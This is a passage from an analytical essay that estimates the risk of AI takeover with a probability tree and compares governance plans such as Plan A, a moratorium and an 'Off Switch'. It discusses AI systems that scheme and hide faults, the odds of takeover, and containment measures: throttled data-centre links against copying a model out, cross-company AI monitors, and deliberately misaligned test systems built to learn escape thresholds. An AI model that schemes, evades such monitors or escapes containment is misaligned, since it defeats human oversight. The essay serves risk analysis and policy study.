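If *s* rises by one percentage point, the total rises by w × (a − b) points. The same increase in *a* adds w × s points, and in *b* it adds w × (1 − s) points. Each input therefore matters more in a branch with a larger weight, and the chance of scheming also matters more where scheming makes a bigger difference to the risk.

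| Ten-point change | New total, from 30.7% |
|---|---|
| Short, not responsible: scheming falls from 45% to 35% | 27.2% |
| Ten points of weight move from short, not responsible to long, responsible | 27.2% |
| Short, not responsible: risk without scheming falls from 10% to 0% | 28.0% |
| Short, not responsible: risk with scheming falls from 80% to 70% | 28.5% |
| Ten points of weight move from short, not responsible to short, responsible | 28.8% |
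| Short, responsible: scheming falls from 35% to 25% | 29.0% |
| Long, responsible: risk with scheming falls from 25% to 15% | 30.5% |

A change in the chance of scheming is more plausible than an equal change in the risk without scheming. Cutting the risk without scheming from 10% to zero would require certainty that score-seeking systems and a gradual loss of control could never end in takeover. People who have thought carefully about scheming still disagree about its probability by tens of percentage points. Using a 10% chance of scheming in every branch would lower the total risk to 13%. Carlsmith's 25% would give 22%, and 40% would give 30%.

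The risk of takeover if the AI schemes is about as uncertain. In the branch with a short lead and an irresponsible developer, someone who expected monitors to catch most schemers might put it at 40%, and someone who expected them to fail might put it at 90%. The total takeover risk would then be 22% or 33%. The best branch hardly affects the total because it is unlikely and fairly safe. An estimator who wants a better forecast should spend most of her effort on the short-lead branches.

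The tree also shows how high someone's estimates would have to be for her to agree with Lifland that a race carries a 75% risk. She might put the chance of scheming at 75%, the risk if AI systems scheme at 90% and the risk if they do not at 30%. Someone who rejects his conclusion can ask which of these three estimates she finds too high.

### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think Plan A permits too much. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty much closer to Plan S. It would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue without risks such as extinction, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Nate Soares, who also works at the institute, thinks survival requires many things to go right. On that view,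 letting AI reach the level of top human experts before pausing is a serious gamble.

The AI Futures Project answers that halts do not last. A treaty with an 8% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, and a 12% chance of lasting 25 years. If it collapsed after three years, a world that had followed Plan A would at least have used better AI systems for three years of safety research. Alexander also worries about how long a treaty would last. According to Hamamoto, he points out that the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

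This reply works only if the systems that Plan A allows are safe enough to use. If alignment is very hard, top-expert systems could take over before the treaty could collapse, and even a fragile halt would be better. If people can control such systems, the systems' research is very valuable. The choice between Plans A and S therefore depends partly on P(takeover | scheming) at that level of ability, and nobody has yet tested safeguards on systems that capable.

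Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. Other critics accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but think it is too far away to justify large sacrifices now.

Kokotajlo replies to the second group that people have predicted for years that AI progress was about to stall, and that AI systems have usually overcome each supposed barrier within a couple of years. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the next barrier, but it does not answer Lee, who doubts how much superintelligence could do once it existed. Still, a takeover may not need anything close to omnipotence, particularly if governments willingly build the robot armies Greenblatt imagines. In the tree,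 Lee's view would lower the risks of takeover both with and without scheming. If all these risks were a tenth as large, the total would be 3%, and the best and worst branches would differ by only 3.5 percentage points, which would make an expensive treaty much harder to justify.

Richard Ngo, who according to gcoleman86 advised on Plan A, called his critique *Selective optimism*. gcoleman86 says Ngo thinks the plan underestimates domestic politics and relies too much on the idea of a sudden jump in capabilities. The charge of selective optimism is partly right about the comparison between plans, because some of Plan A's advantage comes from assuming better decisions. Talks fail in Plans B, C and D because the United States will not let China check its compliance, whereas in Plan A the United States agrees and governments then keep cooperating for a decade.

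The AI Futures Project openly recommends that governments adopt Plan A rather than predicting that they will, and its odds show that it does not expect them to agree. It predicts only what would follow adoption, but those predictions still include many later choices by the same governments, such as whether to keep inspecting data centres when inspections become expensive.

Many people doubt that the plan is politically realistic. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that most politicians do not see AI and China as a single problem. The reader also asks why the United States would not simply take over the AI companies, and thinks it already has the legal power to do so.

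Most of this criticism is a reason to give Plan A less weight, and a critic who gives it 3% is still within the team's range. It gives little reason to change the estimated risk if governments did adopt the plan. The suggestion about nationalisation matters more, because it describes a future that none of the five plans clearly covers. Its place in the four-branch tree would depend on the government's lead and conduct.

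Some critics said that tracking AI chips would require a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The chip rules mainly affect chip factories, large buyers and data centres, so governments would not have to watch everybody. The comparison is less reassuring about Plan A's most unusual rule, which would eventually let either the United States or China halt work on the other's chips, because pharmacies don't give a foreign rival that power.

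James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute considers the scenario's growth of about 50% in one year close to fantasy. Hamamoto agrees that readers should not take the scenario's payments to citizens at face value. Slower growth would not in itself make AI takeover more likely, but the payments are supposed to support people who lose their jobs, and a government that could not afford them might struggle to keep the public behind the deal.

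### Why a treaty's world is different

Even an accurate estimate of the risk under Plan A would not measure how much the treaty reduces that risk. Worlds that reach such a treaty probably have more capable governments, better-informed voters and less hostility between the United States and China than others. Those advantages would lower the risk of takeover even without a treaty. The same selection problem arises in judging a running club's effect on health by its members' health, because unhealthy people rarely join.

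Suppose that 20% of possible worlds have capable governments and 80% do not. Capable governments have a 40% chance of signing a treaty, and the rest have a 2.5% chance. A treaty lowers the risk of takeover from 30% to 15% under capable governments, but only from 50% to 45% under the others, because they enforce it badly. In a thousand worlds:

| | Capable governments | Other governments | Total |
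|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a treaty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Takeovers with a treaty | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Worlds without a treaty | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Takeovers without a treaty | 36 | 390 | 426 |

The risk is 21% with a treaty and about 47% without one, a difference of 26 percentage points. But if the hundred worlds with a treaty had failed to sign it, their risk would have been 34%. The treaty therefore accounts for 13 of the 26 points, and the rest is because worlds that sign treaties would have had a lower risk anyway. Imposing a treaty on a randomly chosen world would lower the risk by only 7 points on average.

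Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, if governments sign only after a frightening accident has shown that their AI systems are unusually dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on why governments sign. *AI 2040* includes both effects, since its leaders fear rogue superintelligence but also cooperate unusually well.

Lifland's estimates may contain the same effect. By his rounded figures, Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but its risk of takeover is 15 percentage points lower. Plan C+ lasts about five months longer than Plan C, but its risk is only 5 points lower. A company willing to pause is likely to have had better security and more careful researchers all along, and forcing a careless company to wait five weeks would not give it those advantages. Five weeks near the end could still be unusually valuable, and a company that pauses would probably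 also spend more on safety.

The same caution applies to moving probability between branches of the tree. Moving ten percentage points from the worst branch to the best lowered the total risk by 3.5 points, assuming those futures became as safe as the ones already in the best branch. If government pressure gave irresponsible leading developers more time and made them behave somewhat better, the risk in those futures might fall from 41.5% to 20% instead of to 6.6%. The total would then fall by only about 2.2 points.

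An estimator can reduce the problem by comparing worlds that are alike until the decision. She might imagine a president in early 2029, with the same advisers and AI systems in both worlds and a China willing to sign, and ask what happens if he accepts Chinese inspectors or refuses them. The failed talks in Plan C are close to the second case. Comparing Plan A with Plan C gives a better idea of how much the inspectors help than comparing Plan A with a race in which nobody considered a deal.

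## How the estimates change what to do first

A treaty would lower takeover risk by making it more likely that leading developers have more time and are more careful, which shifts weight to the safer branches of the four-branch tree. A better monitoring tool would lower the risk within the branches, so takeover would be less likely even if leads stayed short and developers stayed careless.

### Comparing the two

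Total risk is the sum of each branch's weight, *w*, multiplied by the risk in that branch, *r*. When weights and risks change slightly, the total changes by about:

ΔR ≈ Σ(Δw × r) + Σ(w × Δr)

Δ means "the change in" and Σ means "add this up for every branch". The weights must still total 100%, so any weight one branch gains has to come from another.

Suppose five points of weight move from the worst branch (a short lead and irresponsible leaders) to the best (a long lead and responsible leaders). The risk in those futures falls from 41.5% to 6.6%, so the total falls by 1.7 percentage points. Two other changes would save slightly more:

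| Change | Calculation | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Five points of weight move from the worst branch to the best | 5 × (0.415 − 0.066) | 1.7 |
| Ten points move from the worst branch to "short lead, responsible" | 10 × (0.415 − 0.225) | 1.9 |
| Risk in the worst branch falls by a tenth | 50 × 0.0415 | 2.1 |

The formula is approximate because the two kinds of change overlap. Moving five points to the best branch and cutting the worst branch's risk by a tenth would save 3.6 points, not 3.8, because the cut doesn't help the futures that have moved. The calculations also assume that futures that move become as safe as those already in their new branch, which is optimistic for the reasons given in the discussion of treaties.

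### Why the ranking depends on cost

The sizes of these changes are arbitrary. If six points moved to the best branch instead of five, that change would tie for first. The tree shows how much a change would help, but not how much money, time or political effort it would take.

The formula can compare shifting weight between branches with reducing the risk within one. Moving one point of weight from the worst branch to the best removes 0.35 points of risk, and cutting the worst branch's risk by 1% removes 0.21 points. Suppose a donor could spend $50 million either on diplomacy that would move half a point of weight or on a tool that would make the 1% cut. The tool would be slightly better, but if the diplomacy could move a whole point, it would be much better. Guesses about how far a campaign can influence two governments easily differ by a factor of ten, so they can matter more to the choice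 than anything in the tree.

The next $50 million may also achieve less than the last. A field with ten researchers probably has obvious projects that nobody has started, but a field with a thousand may not. Work also has to finish in time, so a ten-year programme to train inspectors would not help in a crisis in 2029, however cheap it was.

### If scheming is likely, or unlikely

The chance of scheming affects the ranking even when costs stay the same. The next table shows how many points of risk each of four changes would remove under different assumptions. The last two changes apply to all branches.

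| Change | Original tree | 70% chance of scheming in every branch | 10% chance in every branch | 10% chance, with risk without scheming tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points of weight move from worst to best | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Ten points move from worst to "short lead, responsible" | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Takeover risk with scheming falls by a tenth | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takeover risk without scheming falls by a tenth | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

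If scheming is likely, work on catching and containing schemers does the most good. Extra time is also worth about three times as much as when scheming is unlikely, because developers need it to find faults that their systems are hiding. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes containment that does not depend on trusting the AI. Data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything a system did, and people would constantly test the defences. Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned systems to learn how capable a system must be to escape.

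Alexander thinks this could contain systems about as capable as the best human experts, but not a superintelligence. Such containment makes time more useful because researchers can get work out of systems they do not yet trust.

If the chance of scheming is 10%, reducing the risk of takeover in the case where AI schemes is about as valuable as reducing it in the case where AI doesn't. If the chance is lower, reducing the risk without scheming is more valuable. If the risk without scheming is also high, the priority shifts to governance, such as rules that stop companies from handing over decisions they cannot take back.

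Human misuse of power also matters more if scheming is unlikely, though the tree excludes it because it is not AI takeover. Greenblatt's estimates leave about 15 percentage points for dictatorships, other power grabs and similar catastrophes. Someone who accepted that figure but put takeover risk at only 13%, because she thought scheming unlikely, would have more reason to fear the people controlling the AI than the AI itself. In the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that nuclear weapons would be of little use to a president trying to become a dictator, whereas a superintelligence would be useful in any political struggle, including a domestic one.

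He wants companies to publish how they train their models, partly so that people know what values the systems have. Publishing this would also help rivals catch up. This is deliberate in Plan A, because the treaty provides the time that a lead would otherwise provide. Without a treaty, publishing everything would shorten the leader's lead, which would be a serious problem if scheming is likely and a smaller one if it is not.

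### If leads are short

Long leads account for only 15% of the weight in the tree, and the two branches that have them contribute 2.1 points of risk. A project that needed a year after the discovery of a scheming system could therefore remove at most 2.1 points. A method that a company could apply within weeks would remove as much if it cut the risk in the worst branch by just a tenth.

This favours tools and decisions that a company can prepare in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions for governments and researchers, including how AI projects should respond to an emergency and what safety research a project should have ready to give to AI systems once they can do it. A company that had not settled these two questions in advance might spend half of a two-month lead deciding what to do instead of doing the work.

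Slow research can still be worth doing now, even if the lead will be short. A three-year study is useful if it ends before the dangerous systems arrive. Only work that has to wait for those systems must fit inside the lead.

### If developers are irresponsible

A tool helps only if companies use it. Suppose a new monitoring system would cut the risk of takeover given scheming by a fifth wherever a company installed it. If every responsible developer with a short lead installed it, the total risk would fall by about 1.3 points. If every developer in the worst branch did too, the risk would fall by another 3.6 points, but if only a quarter of them did, that further reduction would be 0.9 points. A law that raised the share from a quarter to three-quarters would add 1.8 points to the reduction, more than the tool achieves among responsible developers with a short lead.

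Someone who expects irresponsible leaders should therefore put more effort into laws, outside audits and public pressure. Kokotajlo suggests policy specialists work on whistleblower protections, AI chip tracking, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how companies use computing power. He also wants companies to be open about everything except the model weights, so outsiders can "check the AI company's homework", as he puts it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

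Public pressure may work on companies that ignore private warnings, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after incidents that embarrassed it. But a company under pressure may choose safety measures that look good over those that work. Auditors with access to the models can help determine which measures work.

If leaders are responsible, some of this effort is less useful. A company that already wants to install the best monitoring gains more from better monitoring than from a law requiring it. It may still want the law so that its competitors face the same delay.

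### Matching the strategy to the difficulty

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three broad strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon AI will transform the world:

- **Cooperative development**, in which companies and governments work within existing institutions and use AI to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread.
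- **Strategic advantage**, in which one country or a small alliance tries to develop aligned AI first and control it.
- **A global moratorium**, in which countries stop development beyond a certain level of capability.

They rate the difficulty of alignment from 1, where current methods are enough, to 10, where no method works. Cooperative development works best when alignment is easier and there is more time. Strategic advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, but it creates the greatest risks, including an arms race. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium may be the only option unless transformative AI is more than about 20 years away. They also consider a moratorium the hardest of the three strategies to bring about.

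Choosing a strategy from their comparison requires knowing how hard alignment is, and nobody knows that. The best strategy for the most likely case can be a poor choice overall. Suppose alignment has a 70% chance of being easy and a 30% chance of being very hard. Suppose also that cooperative development has a 5% risk of takeover in the easy case and a 90% risk in the hard one, while a moratorium has a 10% risk in both because it might collapse. Cooperative development is better in the more likely case, but its overall risk is 30.5%, about three times that of the moratorium.

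The moratorium's advantage shrinks if governments may refuse it. Suppose a campaign for one has a 20% chance of success, and failure leaves a 35% risk of takeover because the campaign used up time and goodwill. The overall risk with the campaign is then 30%, almost the same as for cooperative development. Anyone who supports a moratorium because alignment might be hard therefore also needs to estimate the risk if the campaign fails.

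### Preparing to stop without stopping yet

Barnett and Scher, who work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think extinction is the likely result if companies build superintelligence soon, and that solving alignment could take decades. They want a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development until researchers have good reason to believe it can resume safely. But they recognise that governments don't currently want a halt, so they mainly argue for preparing an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop development if they chose to.

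They compare four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI, rating each for four kinds of catastrophe:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
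| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements of each scenario's risks, separate from how hard the scenario would be to achieve. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult, would delay AI's benefits, and would not be a complete strategy, because someone would still have to decide how to resume. The AI Futures Project's objection to Plan S, that halts do not last, also applies.

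The case for the Off Switch is stronger than the case for an immediate halt, because the Off Switch can be valuable even if governments can't be persuaded to stop today. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a frightening accident will make them want to stop. Preparation might raise their chance of managing an effective halt in those cases from one-fifth to three-fifths, perhaps because they would otherwise not know where the chips were. It would then produce an effective halt in an extra 6% of all futures. If the halt lowered takeover risk in those futures from 41.5% to 15%, total takeover risk would fall by 1.6 points, nearly as much as from moving five points of probability from the worst branch to the best.

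Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should support the Off Switch too, because its monitoring could also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology. It would also be useful under other strategies. A US government project would need to know what its rivals could do and stop them from stealing its models. Countries that threatened sabotage would need to see each other's projects, and might come to prefer inspections. The main danger is that someone could abuse the power to shut down AI projects. Barnett and Scher hope to limit this danger by sharing control among several countries.

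### Recommending a plan that will probably fail to win support

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", although its forecasters give the plan at most a 15% chance. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen.

The formula partly supports him. Raising the chance of a plan from 5% to 6% removes as much risk as raising it from 50% to 51%, provided the plan works equally well. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A removes 0.47 points of takeover risk, while moving it to Plan C removes only 0.15. A campaign for Plan A would therefore remove more risk than one for Plan C even if it moved only half as much probability. But a plan's low probability may be a sign that it is hard to promote. Persuading a company to spend two months of its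 lead on safety might take far less effort than persuading two rival governments to inspect each other's data centres.

The figures for Plan C matter just as much. Kokotajlo estimates a high risk under Plan C, so he has good reason to keep pushing for a treaty. Greenblatt, whose estimate is much lower, has more reason to value getting companies from Plan D to Plan C. According to Zvi, Greenblatt still thinks Plan A is worth promoting, partly because a worse or incomplete version would help. He thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even without the rest.

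Soares supports trying Plan A for nearly the opposite reason. He doubts it would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown. His view would imply a higher risk for the branch of the tree with a long lead and responsible leaders, unless those leaders used the lead to stop.

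Alexander gives two more reasons to publish an unlikely plan. Voters can use it as a minimum standard by asking whether a politician's proposal would lead anywhere better. Governments would also have a plan to use in a crisis. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in crises, when people turn to whichever plausible plan is ready.

That second reason is convincing only if people do the slow work first. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop, and the president in *AI 2040* cannot wait that long once an intelligence explosion has begun. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start now on the monitoring technology, auditing tools that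 protect private data, and kits that restrict existing chips to running finished models. Even without a treaty, some of this equipment could help a government check that its own companies were following the rules.

### Plans that can survive a mistake

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues against relying on one path. An estimator who follows the formula too closely might do that by putting everything into whichever option came out slightly ahead. As an example, the paper lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan needs. Among them, AI must improve without sudden jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and Google must devote enough computing power to alignment when it could make more money using it elsewhere. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is only 43%.

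The alternative is to use several measures that fail for different reasons. If three measures each had an independent 50% chance of preventing disaster, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. Google's plan partly follows this approach, since Google would try to give its models the right goals and also limit the harm if that fails. The post recommends that companies explain what they would do if any main step failed, and that governments require plans for a range of futures, such as faster and slower AI progress.

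Counting conditions is a poor way to choose between plans, though. The post recommends focusing on the paths that need the fewest conditions, and reads Barnett and Scher's report as implying that the Off Switch needs the fewest. But one of its conditions is that rival governments cooperate. If that has a 10% chance, the Off Switch is less likely to succeed than a plan with eight conditions that each have a 90% chance. The post concedes in a footnote that what matters is the chance that all the conditions hold.

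Plan A, Plan S and the Off Switch are also less varied than they look, because all three depend on governments finding and controlling large numbers of chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that researchers might publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would defeat all three plans. Alexander accepts that a deal between distrustful countries becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to build such AI. The reader would restrict publication as well as chips. Kokotajlo replies that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are, but he is open to stricter measures if there is political support and a way to limit the harm.

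A broader set of measures would therefore include something that does not depend on chips, such as alignment research or defences against AI-designed viruses. It makes more sense to put most of the money into the worst branch, which has half the weight and two-thirds of the risk, than to split it evenly. Some money for each of the other branches also makes sense, because the first few projects there are likely to be cheap for what they achieve.

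The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this objection. A ten-year slowdown gives people more chances to notice errors than a one-year race, but some of Plan A's choices, such as publishing research, could not be undone.

### When delay costs more than it saves

Every measure that gains time also delays whatever good AI would do. People who think takeover is unlikely may reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it. Zvi expects superintelligence soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. He mentions Joshua Saxe, who asks why people haven't learned from the example of radiologists, whom AI was predicted to replace but hasn't. The example is good evidence that hospitals change slowly, but weaker evidence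 about what the most capable AI systems could do.

Alexander supports Plan A but takes the harms of delay seriously. He describes blocking technological progress as historically one of the worst possible bets, leading to poverty and avoidable deaths. He also expects other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, to build up while people wait for an AI that could help prevent them. He thinks that after decades, not centuries, another year of alignment work would remove less risk than those dangers added.

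How long a delay is worth having depends strongly on the starting risk. Suppose the first year of delay removes five percentage points of takeover risk, each later year removes half as much as the one before, and every year adds 0.3 points of risk from other disasters. The fifth year is then barely worthwhile, and a sixth would add more risk than it removes. If the takeover risk and each year's reduction in it were a tenth as large, only the first year would be worthwhile. Counting the lives that AI medicine might save would shorten both delays.

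Alexander replies to enthusiasts for rapid progress that even Plan A's slow world would grow faster than the fast world they expect, and would have cures for cancer by 2035. This argument works only for people who accept his forecasts of what AI could do. If AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology, he says, he would be wrong about everything and none of this would matter much. The plan's downsides would still matter, though, because governments would have restricted useful computers for years with little benefit.

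Such a sceptic would have little reason to try to make a long lead more likely, but might still want protections that cause less delay. A two-week audit, or a law that let employees report a dangerous model without losing their jobs, would postpone very little. If every takeover risk in the tree were a tenth as large, cutting the risk in the worst branch by a tenth would still save 0.2 points. That could justify an audit even if it did not justify a ten-year slowdown.
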